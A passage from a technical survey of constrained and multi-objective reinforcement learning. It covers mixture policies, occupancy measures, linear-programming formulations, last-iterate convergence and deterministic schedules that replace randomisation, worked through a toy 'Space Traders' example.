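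Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, treat closeness to an expert as one case of a wider problem. The user specifies a convex target set, and the agent must find a mixture whose expected measurements fall inside it. Their algorithm is a repeated game between two players. In each round, one player updates a set of weights to point towards the directions in which the measurements miss the target, and the other uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for those weights. After T rounds, the algorithm returns an equal-weight mixture of the T policies.

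Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that the distance between the mixture's expected measurements and the target set exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most

(B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

Here B is the maximum length of a measurement vector in one step, ε₀ is how far the learner may fall short of the best policy in each round, and ε₁ is the error in estimating a policy's measurements. More rounds shrink only the first term. With B = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε₀ = ε₁ = 0, the bound is 100/√T, so it guarantees a distance of 1 only after 10,000 rounds, each of which may involve training a policy. In practice, Miryoosefi and colleagues stop when the average of the measurements is close enough to the target.

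They tested the method on a small grid in which a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2, and the reward at least −0.17. After about 8,000 steps, the method met the safety constraint with a reward similar to that of an existing method for constrained learning. It could also keep the rover's visits to cells close to evenly spread over part of the grid, a constraint the existing method could not handle. To save time, the algorithm keeps every policy it has trained and reuses an old one when it is good enough for the new weights.

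*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) applies a similar procedure to a fixed set of past data. In each round, the algorithm averages the policies and, separately, the weights from all rounds so far. It checks how much better new weights could do against the average policy, and how much better a new policy could do against the average weights. When the gap between the two results is small enough, it returns the average policy.

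### When the average meets the constraint and the last policy does not

Space Traders shows why these algorithms need the average. A common way to learn under a constraint is the primal-dual method, which raises the weight on success when the current policy misses the floor and lowers it when the policy exceeds the floor. If the weight is just below 90, the best policy is TI, which misses the floor by 0.03. If it is just above 90, the best policy is II, which exceeds the floor by 0.12 and so lowers the weight four times as fast as TI raises it. The method therefore settles into about four rounds of TI for each round of II, and the average of its policies is the 80/20 mixture. Depending on when training stops, the final policy is either TI, which breaks the constraint, or II, which takes almost twice the necessary time.

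Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, report the same oscillation in a constrained problem with a single decision between two actions. They object to the usual remedy of returning a mixture because the user has to store every policy from training, and because the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so any one policy may violate it badly. Even the average may violate the constraint slightly, since the standard guarantee allows an error of ε in both the reward and the constraints.

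Storage is the easier objection to answer, provided the estimates of each policy's return are good. With m constraints and one reward there are m + 1 objectives, so m + 1 of the stored policies are enough. A linear program can choose them and set their draw probabilities, and the user can delete the others. Space Traders has one constraint, so two policies remain. The base policies in Main and Randour's result may need memory, but *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that stationary ones are enough in a class of processes that end under every policy.

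Deleting policies doesn't answer the other objection, since the agent still switches between TI and II. Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose final policy, or "last iterate", meets the constraints without averaging. Many of these methods add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choice of action is. With the bonus, each price has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with the price instead of jumping from TI to II when the price passes 90. The price and the policy can then settle together.

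Lu and colleagues prove such guarantees for any number of constraints. If their method nearly solves the problem for each setting of the Lagrange multipliers (the weights on the constraints) before adjusting them, the number of policy updates grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. A simpler version, which makes only one policy update per adjustment after a careful start, needs roughly 1/ε^3.5. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the bound by 4 for the first version and by about 11 for the second. The closest earlier result in their comparison, by Müller and others (2024), applies to episodes of fixed length and has a rate of 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 1,000. Several other methods have faster rates than Müller's but assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, which is hard to arrange in practice.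 A 2026 method by Mondal and Aggarwal achieves 1/ε⁴ without this assumption, but it handles only one constraint. All these rates are upper bounds, so a method with a worse rate may still be faster on a given problem.

With a last-iterate guarantee, the agent follows the same policy in every episode. The constraint still bounds only the expected return, so an individual episode may fall short of it. The policy is also random in general, so the agent draws a new action at every step.

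## Randomising at every step

An agent that follows a mixture policy has to remember throughout the episode which base policy it drew, whereas a stationary stochastic policy needs no such memory. When all objectives share one discount factor, every mixture policy has a stationary stochastic policy with the same expected return.

In the three-action example, an agent can toss a fair coin before each action, taking a₁ on heads and a₂ on tails. It receives (1.5, 1.5) per step on average, so its expected return at γ = 0.9 is (15, 15), the same as if it tossed the coin only once, at the start. With several states, the probabilities that match the mixture's expected return are less obvious, because the base policies visit the states with different frequencies.

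### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. For state s and action a,

ρ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a),

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. In the three-action example, "always a₁" has an occupancy of 10 for a₁ and 0 for the other two actions.

If r(s,a) is the average reward vector for taking action a in state s, the expected return is

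E[G] = Σ ρ(s,a) · r(s,a),

with the sum over all pairs of state and action. The expected return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return whatever the rewards are. The occupancy measure of a mixture is the average of its base policies' occupancy measures, weighted by the draw probabilities.

Suppose the agent in Space Traders chooses TT (teleport both ways) or II (the indirect route both ways) with equal probability. Episodes last at most two steps, so the occupancies are finite without discounting, and each is the probability that the ship takes the corresponding route.

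| Planet and route | TT | II | Even draw | Share at that planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, teleport | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, indirect | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.459 |
| B, indirect | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.541 |

The last column gives the action probabilities of the matching stationary stochastic policy. In each state, it divides the mixture's occupancy for an action by the mixture's total occupancy for that state:

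π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_b ρ(s,b).

At planet B the probability of teleporting is 0.425/0.925. With these probabilities the ship reaches B in 92.5 per cent of episodes and gets home in 86.1 per cent. The outward leg takes 6 units of time on average and the return leg takes 5. The expected return is (0.861, −11.0), exactly the average of the returns of TT and II.

Averaging the two policies' action probabilities with equal weights would give a teleport probability of 0.5 at B and an expected return of (0.856, −10.6). A user who requires a success probability of 0.86 could accept the mixture but not this policy. Equal weights are wrong because a ship that drew TT fails to reach B 15 per cent of the time, so a ship at B is more likely to have drawn II. The figure of 0.459 is the probability that a ship at B drew TT. Tossing a fair coin at each planet is equivalent to drawing TT, TI, IT or II with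 equal probability, which is a different mixture.

The error can be much larger when the base policies differ more in how often they visit a state. If the mixture picks each of two policies with equal probability, and one visits a state 100 times as often as the other, its actions should have 100 times the weight in that state. Plain averaging weights both policies equally.

### Why the conversion always works

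The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof that covers every policy, including policies with memory. Let d(s) be the total occupancy of state s, and μ(s) the probability that an episode starts there. Each visit to a state s′ is either the start of the episode or a transition from somewhere else, so

d(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ ρ(s,a) · P(s′|s,a),

again summing over all pairs s and a. By the definition of π, ρ(s,a) equals d(s)·π(a|s). Substituting this gives a set of linear equations for d that involves only π and the environment. The visits of an agent that follows π satisfy the same equations, and for γ < 1 the equations have only one solution. The new policy therefore visits every state as often as the original, and takes the actions there in the same proportions.

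Under SER, stationary stochastic policies can achieve every expected return that policies with memory can. They match mixture policies only in expected returns, because an agent that tosses a coin at every step can take a₁ and a₂ in the same episode, which neither base policy does.

The probabilities also depend on where episodes start. With one objective, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, but the blog post gives an example with a constraint in which no stationary policy is best for every starting distribution. There are two states, left and right, and the discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts. On the right the agent earns 1 on both objectives. On the left it can stay and earn nothing, or move and earn 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second. The user wants the highest average on the first objective, with an average of at least zero on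 the second.

If 80 per cent of episodes start on the left, the agent should stay there with probability 0.75. It then averages 0.4 on the first objective and 0 on the second. The best deterministic policy always stays, and averages only 0.2 on the first. If 90 per cent of episodes start on the left, the same stochastic policy averages −0.125 on the second objective, which breaks the constraint. A policy can therefore fail to meet the constraint if the designer gets the starting distribution wrong, even when everything else in the model is right.

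### Optimising over occupancy measures

The equations for visits do more than verify the conversion. Any set of non-negative numbers ρ(s,a) that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, so a designer can search over these numbers directly:

maximise u(Σ ρ(s,a) · r(s,a)), subject to ρ(s,a) ≥ 0 and Σₐ ρ(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ ρ(s,a) · P(s′|s,a) for every state s′.

The constraints are linear, and when u is concave, the objective is concave in ρ, so every local maximum is a global one. The designer solves for ρ and then obtains the policy by dividing each entry of ρ by the total for its state, as in the table. In a state that the agent never visits, the policy can choose any action.

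If the utility is a floor on one objective, the problem is a linear program, which means that both the objective and the constraints are linear. For Space Traders with a floor of 0.88, let x be the occupancies at planet A and y those at planet B, with subscripts for the three routes:

minimise 12x_I + 5.5x_D + 10y_I + 7.9y_D

subject to

x_I + x_D + x_T = 1,

y_I + y_D + y_T = x_I + 0.9x_D + 0.85x_T,

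y_I + 0.9y_D + 0.85y_T ≥ 0.88,

with no variable below zero. The solution is x_T = 0.8, x_I = 0.2 and y_I = 0.88. The ship teleports out with probability 0.8, takes the indirect route out otherwise, and always takes the indirect route home. This is the 80/20 mixture of TI and II, which the designer has now found without first searching for base policies.

When the utility is the minimum component of the expected return, the problem is also a linear program. The designer adds a variable z, requires every component to be at least z, and maximises z. When the utility is a sum of logarithms, the designer needs a solver for concave problems instead.

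The linear program has one variable for each pair of state and action. With 100 states and three actions, it has 300 variables, while there are 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. But *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes linear programming as computationally challenging even for small problems, because of the number of constraints. Linear programming also requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have. For countably many states, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* replaces the infinite program with finite ones whose optimal values converge to that of the infinite program.

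Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that deciding whether any stationary deterministic policy meets a set of floors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The proof starts from the classic hard problem of finding a route that visits each of N towns once and returns to the start. The agent moves between towns and earns 1 each time it leaves the first one. If it follows a deterministic policy and comes back every m steps, its return is 1/(1 − γᵐ). So if a floor and a ceiling together fix the return at 1/(1 − γᴺ), a deterministic policy can meet them only by making a complete tour. A stochastic policy may reach the same average without a tour, for instance by choosing at random between a shorter loop and a route that never comes back, and a linear program can check whether any stochastic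 policy reaches it.

The conversion is also useful after training, when an algorithm has returned a mixture of many policies. In a small problem, the designer can average their occupancy measures and compute one stationary policy from the result. In a large problem, the designer can record episodes from the mixture and train a new policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each step by its discount. In each state, an action's weighted share of the recorded steps estimates its share of the occupancy. A neural network will reproduce these shares only approximately, so the designer has to measure the new policy's returns.

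### How few random choices are enough

The stochastic policy for Space Traders randomises only at planet A. This follows from a general property of linear programs: some optimal solution has no more nonzero variables than there are constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be non-negative. With n states and K floors there are n + K constraints. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one nonzero variable, which leaves at most K nonzero variables for extra actions. The solution above has three nonzero variables for two planets and one floor.

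Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove the bound for countably many states in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*. If at least one policy meets all K constraints, some optimal stationary stochastic policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic one. The extra actions may all be in one state or spread over several. For long-run average rewards with K constraints, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that the agent need not randomise in more than K states if every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

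With a concave utility over d objectives, an optimal policy needs at most d − 1 extra actions, as long as increasing an objective never lowers utility. The designer can take the best attainable return, use all but one of its components as lower bounds, and maximise the remaining one. The resulting policy is at least as good, and the problem has only d − 1 lower bounds.

The bound applies to well-chosen optimal policies, not to every conversion. The policy that matches the even mixture of TT and II has two extra actions, one at each planet, although there is only one constraint. It is also slower than necessary. It succeeds with probability 0.861 and takes 11 units of time, while an agent that teleports out with probability 0.925 and takes the indirect route in all other cases has the same success probability and takes 9.5.

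A policy with one extra action can still randomise forever, as in the three-action example, where the agent tosses a coin before every action. Feinberg and Shwartz prove that there is always another optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic from some time step onward. Before that step, its action probabilities may depend on the time step, and randomisation adds at most K actions in total, counted over all combinations of time step and state.

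At γ = 0.9, for example, the agent can take a₁ for six steps, randomise once at the seventh, taking a₁ with probability 0.59 and a₂ otherwise, and then take a₂ forever. The first six steps account for 46.9 per cent of the total discounted weight and the seventh for 5.3 per cent, so a₁ receives half the weight on average and the expected return is (15,15).

### Splitting a stochastic policy into deterministic ones

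Conversely, designers can turn a stationary stochastic policy into a mixture. If the stochastic policy uses m more actions than a deterministic one, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) show in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* how to construct a mixture of at most m + 1 stationary deterministic policies with the same occupancy measure. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. K + 1 policies are therefore enough to match an optimal policy under K constraints.

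Their algorithm starts with any deterministic policy that uses only actions the stochastic policy also uses. In each state where the stochastic policy randomises, the algorithm divides the remaining occupancy of the chosen action by the number of visits the deterministic policy makes to that state. The smallest of these ratios is the largest weight the deterministic policy can have in the mixture without exceeding any action's remaining occupancy. The algorithm gives the policy that weight and subtracts its share of the occupancy. This uses up at least one action, so the algorithm switches to another action in that state and repeats.

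The stochastic policy that matches the even draw of TT and II can be split into a mixture of deterministic policies, starting with TI. At A, teleporting has an occupancy of 0.5 and TI visits the state once, so the ratio is 0.5. At B, the indirect route has an occupancy of 0.5 and TI visits the state 0.85 times, so the ratio is 0.588. TI gets the smaller ratio, 0.5, as its weight. This uses up teleporting from A, and the next policy is II. At B, 0.075 remains for the indirect route and 0.425 for teleporting, so II gets a weight of 0.075 and IT gets 0.425. The mixture's expected return is again (0.861, −11.0).

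Starting with TT instead gives back the original even draw, so the same occupancy measure can come from quite different mixtures. The mixture that starts with TI gives a weight of 0.425 to IT, which takes 3.5 units longer than TI and is no safer. Such a policy can appear only because the stochastic policy was suboptimal. If a policy is optimal for some linear weighting, so is every policy in its split, as with any mixture.

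*Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) combines the two steps for constrained problems. The designer computes an optimal stationary policy, then splits it into a short list of deterministic policies. Neighbouring policies in the list differ in one state, so the designer can store the whole list as one policy and a few changes.

### Linear weights in theory and in practice

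The conversion implies that the expected returns of stationary stochastic policies form a convex set, since they make up the whole attainable set. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set had an irregular shape, and that linear weights therefore could not find all its Pareto-optimal points. They prove that the set is convex and that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of non-negative weights. They acknowledge that convexity also follows from Kallenberg's 1983 result on occupancy measures, but also give a direct proof, which shows how a learner can move through the set.

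Changing the action probabilities in one state moves the expected return along a straight line. Lu, Herman and Yu give an example with two states, where the agent moves to either with equal probability whatever it does, and the discount factor is 0.5. The two actions give rewards of (1,5) and (5,1) in the first state, and (10,1) and (5,2) in the second. An agent that starts in the first state makes 1.5 discounted visits there and 0.5 to the second. If it chooses evenly in both states, its expected return is (8.25, 5.25). Changing the probabilities in one state alone then raises one objective and lowers the other. Raising the probability of the first action to 0.6 in the first state and to 1 in the second improves both, giving (8.9, 5.6). Lu, Herman and Yu prove that joint changes like this can move the return in any direction unless it is already optimal for some weights.

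A learner that improves a linear score will still struggle to find the policies between the corners. In Space Traders, for example, the mixtures of TI and II are optimal only when the weight on success is exactly 90. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that designers don't know the exact weight in practice, and that even with the right weight, an algorithm would return an arbitrary one of the tied policies. The same problem arises with the Lagrange multipliers of a constrained problem. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the optimal multipliers merge the objectives into one reward, but some deterministic policy is always optimal for that reward, even when every deterministic policy is suboptimal for the original problem.

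Lu, Herman and Yu add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to each reward, in practice an entropy bonus. This curves the upper surface of the attainable set, so the best policy no longer jumps from corner to corner when the weights change. They tested the algorithm on four simulated robots, with objectives such as forward speed and control effort. Over five runs per robot, it learned faster and reached higher scores than two earlier methods based on linear weights. On one robot, raising the bonus coefficient from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the final score, because the agent was optimising a noticeably different reward.

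These robot experiments are weak evidence about combining policies because their score was a linear weighting of the objectives, which a deterministic policy can maximise. In the small two-state example, however, the algorithm recovered nearly the whole curved surface with a moderate bonus but fluctuated between corners without one.

### When the objectives have different discount factors

Everything so far in this section relies on a single discount factor. Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, define multi-objective problems with a separate discount factor for each objective, and note that most of the literature assumes these factors are equal. Different factors are natural when the objectives have different time scales, as with investments or projects of different lengths.

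Each discount factor then has its own occupancy measure, and one stationary policy may be unable to match them all. In Main and Randour's example of an agent that decides when to move on from the second objective to the first, with discount factors of 1/2 and 3/4 respectively, moving on after two steps returns (3.25, 1.5). To imitate this, a stationary policy has to move on with some fixed probability q at each step, which returns

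(1 + 12q/(1 + 3q), 2/(1 + q)).

Under the first objective's discount factor, the two visits to the starting state have a total weight of 1.75 and the decision to move on has a weight of 0.75, so the conversion gives q = 3/7. The resulting return is (3.25, 1.4), which matches only in the first objective. Under the second factor, the conversion gives q = 1/3 and a return of (3, 1.5), which matches only in the second. The returns of the stationary stochastic policies trace a curve between (4,1) and (1,2), so they no longer form a convex set. These policies still do better than a random draw between the two stationary deterministic policies.

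Choosing better probabilities does not always remove the shortfall. In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) maximise a sum of rewards with different discount factors, and prove that in some finite problems every stationary policy, random or not, falls short of the optimum by at least a fixed amount. Constraints also make the stationary case computationally hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a result by Feinberg (2000) that checking feasibility is NP-hard for m states and 2m − 1 constraints with distinct discount factors.

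The optimum can be reached again if the policy may depend on the time step. For constrained problems with unequal discount factors, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1995) proves that some optimal policy randomises only before a certain step, with at most K extra actions, and is stationary and deterministic afterwards. For unconstrained problems with finitely many states and actions, Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) prove that some deterministic policy that depends on the state and the time step is optimal, and that it stops depending on time from some step onward.

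## Switching over time without randomness

A policy that depends on the time step can be useful even when all objectives share one discount factor. In the three-action example, the agent can alternate between a₁ and a₂, starting with a₁. Because both this policy and the environment are deterministic, every episode has the same return.

Counting the first step as step 0, action a₁ earns 3 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which adds up to 3(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 3/(1 − γ²). Action a₂ earns the same amounts one step later, so the return is

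(3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²)).

At γ = 0.9, alternation has an expected return of (15.79, 14.21), which dominates the (10, 10) of "always a₃". If utility is the minimum of the two expected returns, alternation scores 14.21, compared with 10 for the best stationary deterministic policy and 15 for the coin toss.

Roijers and colleagues use the example to illustrate a theorem that White proved in 1982. In a process that never ends, a time-varying deterministic policy can dominate a stationary deterministic policy that is undominated among stationary deterministic ones. Roijers and colleagues also note that the argument holds for finite horizons and for long-run average rewards. With average rewards, alternation earns exactly 1.5 per step in each objective, so the coin has no advantage over it. A planner with several objectives who rules out randomness therefore can't restrict the search to stationary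 policies, although a planner with one objective can.

### How patient the agent has to be

Roijers and colleagues give γ > 0.5 as the condition under which alternation dominates "always a₃", but alternation also dominates at γ = 0.5. Its return on the first objective is always higher because a₁ comes first. On the second objective, its return is at least as high when 3γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1/(1 − γ), which simplifies to 3γ ≥ 1 + γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. At γ = 1/2, alternation returns (4,2) and "always a₃" returns (2,2).

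This threshold applies only to alternation. An agent that takes a₁ once and then a₂ forever has the return

(3, 3γ/(1 − γ)).

This schedule's first component is at least 1/(1 − γ) when γ ≤ 2/3, and its second is at least 1/(1 − γ) when γ ≥ 1/3, so it dominates "always a₃" for every γ from 1/3 to 2/3. At γ = 0.4, for example, it returns (3, 2), while "always a₃" returns (1.67, 1.67). Alternation returns (3.57, 1.43), which is worse than "always a₃" on the second objective. For every discount factor from 1/3 upwards, at least one of the two schedules dominates "always a₃".

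When γ is below 1/3, no deterministic sequence of the three actions dominates "always a₃". Any other sequence has a first step where it departs from a₃. Both policies earn the same rewards before that step, so only the rewards from then on matter. If the sequence takes a₁ there, it earns nothing on the second objective at that step and at most 3 at each later step, for a discounted total of at most 3γ/(1 − γ). "Always a₃" earns 1/(1 − γ) on that objective over the same period, which is more because 3γ < 1. If the sequence takes a₂ instead, it falls short on the first objective in the same way.

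At γ = 0.3, for example, "always a₃" returns (1.43, 1.43). Playing a₁ once and then a₂ forever returns (3, 1.29), which does not dominate "always a₃". An even draw between a₁ and a₂ still dominates it, with an expected return of (2.14, 2.14).

### When a schedule can replace the coin

If an agent uses only a₁ and a₂, its return depends only on the share of the discounted weight that falls on a₁. Step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, and these weights add up to 1. The even draw gives a₁ an expected share of one half. A schedule can match that share if some of the weights add up to exactly one half.

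The first step has weight 1 − γ, so a schedule that starts with a₁ gives a₁ a share of at least 1 − γ, and one that starts with a₂ gives it at most γ. When γ < 1/2, no schedule gives a₁ a share strictly between γ and 1 − γ. At γ = 0.3, this gap runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The gap also explains the threshold of 1/3. A schedule of a₁ and a₂ dominates "always a₃" only if the share of a₁ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and when γ < 1/3 the gap contains that whole range.

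The gap recurs on a smaller scale at every later step. After n steps, the shares still reachable lie in 2ⁿ intervals of length γⁿ, with a total length of (2γ)ⁿ. When γ < 1/2, this total shrinks to zero as n grows, so there is a gap between any two reachable shares, even though there are infinitely many of them.

When γ ≥ 1/2, the achievable shares have no gaps, and a greedy rule produces a schedule for any share. The agent tracks how much of a₁'s target weight remains. At each step it takes a₁ if the step's weight fits within that remainder, and a₂ otherwise.

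For (15,15) at γ = 0.9, the agent needs to give a₁ a total weight of 0.5. The first six steps have weights 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 0.4686, so the agent takes a₁ six times and has 0.0314 left to assign. The next five steps each have a larger weight than that, so it takes a₂ five times. The twelfth step has weight 0.03138, so it takes a₁ again. That leaves 0.00006, and the agent takes a₂ for the next 59 steps before a step's weight is small enough for a₁. If it kept taking a₂ after the twelfth step, its return would be (14.998, 15.002).

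The rule works because the debt never exceeds the total weight of the remaining steps, which is γᵗ at step t. If the agent takes a₁, the debt and the remaining weight fall by the same amount, so the bound still holds. If it takes a₂, the debt was smaller than the weight of that step, (1 − γ)γᵗ. When 1 − γ ≤ γ, that weight is at most γᵗ⁺¹, the weight remaining after the step, so the bound holds again. Since the remaining weight shrinks to zero, the debt does too.

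### The general theorem

The same problem arises in repeated games, where players play the same game many times and each receives a discounted sum of payoffs. The payoff vector has one component per player instead of one per objective. Game theorists often assume that players can coordinate on a public coin toss, then ask what happens without it. Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, studied the set of payoffs that players can reach in such games. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, credit him with the general result and restate its proof.

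Suppose the agent can choose any of m reward vectors at every step. If γ > 1 − 1/m, then for any mixture of these vectors, some deterministic sequence of choices has exactly the same return. A greedy algorithm constructs this sequence. It first gives each vector a weight equal to its probability in the mixture. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, …, it chooses the vector with the largest remaining weight and subtracts the step's discount weight, (1 − γ)γ^t, from it. The condition on γ ensures that the largest remaining weight is always enough to cover the step.

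Some vector always qualifies if 1 − γ ≤ 1/m. The debts at step t add up to γᵗ, so the largest is at least γᵗ/m, which is at least the step's weight, (1 − γ)γᵗ. The argument also covers γ = 1 − 1/m. *Refundable Deposits* (2026), which uses the theorem to study cooperation in games with finitely many rounds, includes this case in its bound and counts only the corners of the feasible set.

A bound on the discount factor based on the number of corners can still be higher than necessary. With d objectives, a Pareto-optimal return can be written as a mixture of at most d vectors, and the agent can apply the rule to those alone. A discount factor of 1 − 1/d is then enough, however many actions there are. This is 1/2 for two objectives and 2/3 for three. In the example with rewards (3,0,0), (0,3,0) and (0,0,3), an equal split requires a discount factor of at least 2/3, because the first action gets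 a share of at least 1 − γ, which is more than one third when γ < 2/3.

Fudenberg and Maskin point out that a schedule cannot replace a coin flip for very impatient players. If the discount factor is near zero, the return is close to the first reward, whatever comes later.

### Keeping the rest of the schedule near the target

The greedy schedule for (15,15) takes almost all of its a₁ steps at the start. After six steps, the value of the remaining sequence, discounted from that point, is about (1.8, 28.2). In a repeated game this can break an agreement, because the first player has little left to gain and may do better by leaving.

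Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) show that for any tolerance ε there is a discount factor above which some deterministic sequence hits the target exactly and keeps the value of the remaining sequence within ε of the target at every step. The same discount factor works for every target that gives each player at least ε more than that player can guarantee when the others play against them. This corrects their claim in an earlier paper that players without a public coin could reach their targets only approximately.

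The construction first builds short cycles of actions whose values are close to the target, then applies the greedy rule to the cycles. In the three-action example, the cycles can be "a₁ then a₂" and "a₂ then a₁". Repeating the first forever returns (15.79, 14.21), and repeating the second returns (14.21, 15.79). Each cycle lasts two steps, which makes the discount factor from one cycle to the next 0.81. This is above 1/2, so the greedy rule can mix the two cycles evenly. The agent plays the first cycle three times, the second six times, the first once more, and so on. The return is still exactly (15, 15), but the return from any later step onward now stays within 2.2 of 15 in both objectives.

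Schedules of this kind also work well when the designer underestimates the discount factor. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) shows that if a sequence's remaining payoffs, measured as averages per step, stay within certain bounds at one discount factor, they stay within the same bounds at any larger one. Suppose the designer plans for γ = 0.9 but the user's true discount factor is 0.95, at which an even split is (30,30). The schedule of two-step cycles returns between 29.2 and 30.8 in each objective, while the schedule that starts with six steps of a₁ returns about (17.7, 42.3).

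All these results assume that the objectives share one discount factor. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, study a prize that goes to either a patient or an impatient player at every step. This is the three-action example without a₃ and with a separate discount factor for each objective. If both factors are at least 1/2, each player's individual payoff can take any value from the lowest to the highest. But for some combinations, with the impatient player's factor just above 1/2 and the patient player's higher, no two reachable pairs of payoffs are joined by an unbroken line of reachable pairs.

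They also prove that when the patient player's factor is at least 1/2, the Pareto frontier is nowhere continuous. A user who slightly raises the floor on the patient objective may therefore lose a sizeable amount on the other. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) had claimed that a public coin adds nothing in this case either, but Salonen and Vartiainen show that it does. They leave open how common fully disconnected sets are at other discount factors.

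This is compatible with Feinberg and Shwartz's result for unequal discount factors, which is about the best return for given weights, not the returns in between.

### Several states and random transitions

In the three-action example, the agent can choose any reward vector at any step, whatever it did before. With several states, an early choice can restrict later ones, and a discount factor close to 1 no longer guarantees that schedules can fill the gaps.

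Letting a deterministic policy vary over time doesn't help in Space Traders, even though it has no discounting. The ship visits each planet at most once, so the time step gives the agent no information beyond its position. There are still only nine deterministic policies, and no schedule within an episode can match the 80/20 mixture of TI and II.

The greedy rule carries over when the agent keeps returning to the same state. Suppose the environment is deterministic and two base policies each take the agent on a round trip of L steps from the same starting state. Each round trip then works like a single reward vector, with a discount factor of γ^L from one trip to the next. The agent can reach every return between those of the two policies if γ^L is at least 1/2. At γ = 0.9, this holds for round trips of up to six steps. With seven steps, γ^L is 0.478, and an agent that only chooses between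 the two trips cannot produce an even split.

When transitions are random, the agent no longer knows which reward comes next, so the debt argument needs a separate target for each state the agent may reach after an action. These targets must average to the right value, and some deterministic policy must attain each target from its state. No bound on the discount factor alone can ensure this.

Random transitions can also let a deterministic policy match a mixture, if the agent remembers past states. Suppose the captain in Space Traders notes the weather before departure, rain falls on 20 per cent of days, and weather has no effect on any route. A policy that follows II after rain and TI otherwise is deterministic, since the same observations always lead to the same actions. Its expected return equals that of the 80/20 mixture of TI and II, because the weather replaces the coin toss that would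 choose between them.

### A clock and a commitment

An agent following a schedule has to keep track of its place in it. Alternating a₁ and a₂ takes one bit of memory, to store the last action. The greedy rule requires the current step and the remaining debts. The agent can usually stop counting after a while, because late steps have little effect on the return. At γ = 0.9, all steps after the fiftieth together change each component of the return by at most 0.15.

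The agent also has to stick to its original schedule. Suppose it aims for (15,15) but computes a new schedule at every step and ignores the past. The environment has one state, so the agent faces the same problem each time and computes the same schedule. With the greedy rule, that schedule always begins with a₁, so the agent takes a₁ forever and gets a return of (30,0). To reach (15,15) while recomputing, it would have to carry over the shortfall from earlier steps.

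For the same reason, an agent can't follow a schedule by taking the action that looks best under one stored value per state. Roijers and colleagues note that this method can produce a time-dependent policy only if the values also depend on time. Time-dependent values are standard when the process has a fixed end and the planner can store one table per step, but a process that never ends would need infinitely many tables.

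### How many schedules are worth keeping

A designer who doesn't yet know the user's utility function may want to compute every Pareto-optimal return and let the user choose. A finite convex coverage set is enough if randomness is allowed, but otherwise the list of returns may be enormous.

Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, give conditions that keep the list of Pareto-optimal returns manageable. If episodes last at most D steps, rewards are whole numbers within a range R, transitions are deterministic, and there is no discounting, then a problem with q objectives has at most (RD + 1)^(q − 1) Pareto-optimal returns. For example, an agent that chooses between rewards of (1,0) and (0,1) at each of 20 steps has over a million policies but only 21 different returns, because the return depends only on how many times it chose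 (1,0).

Removing any one of these conditions can make the number of returns grow exponentially with the length of the episode. With the same choices and γ = 1/2, the rewards at successive steps count for 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, like the digits of a binary number, so every sequence gives a different return. The two components always have the same total, so no return dominates another, and all 2²⁰ are Pareto optimal. Whole-number rewards that double at each step have the same effect without discounting. If the process never ends, the number of Pareto-optimal returns is infinite. In the three-action example at γ = 0.9, every point between (30,0) and (0,30) is the return of some schedule.

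Mandow and colleagues measured the growth on a small grid in which a submarine moves right or down to reach a treasure on the sea floor. When both moves are possible, the submarine goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. The objectives are the value of the treasure and the number of moves. The exact calculation finished within the 96-hour limit only for grids of up to six columns. They also tried rounding the return vectors at each stage so that near-identical ones merge.

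| Columns | Exact number of Pareto-optimal returns | Rounded to 0.01 | Rounded to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 56 | 45 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,542 | 182 | 29 |
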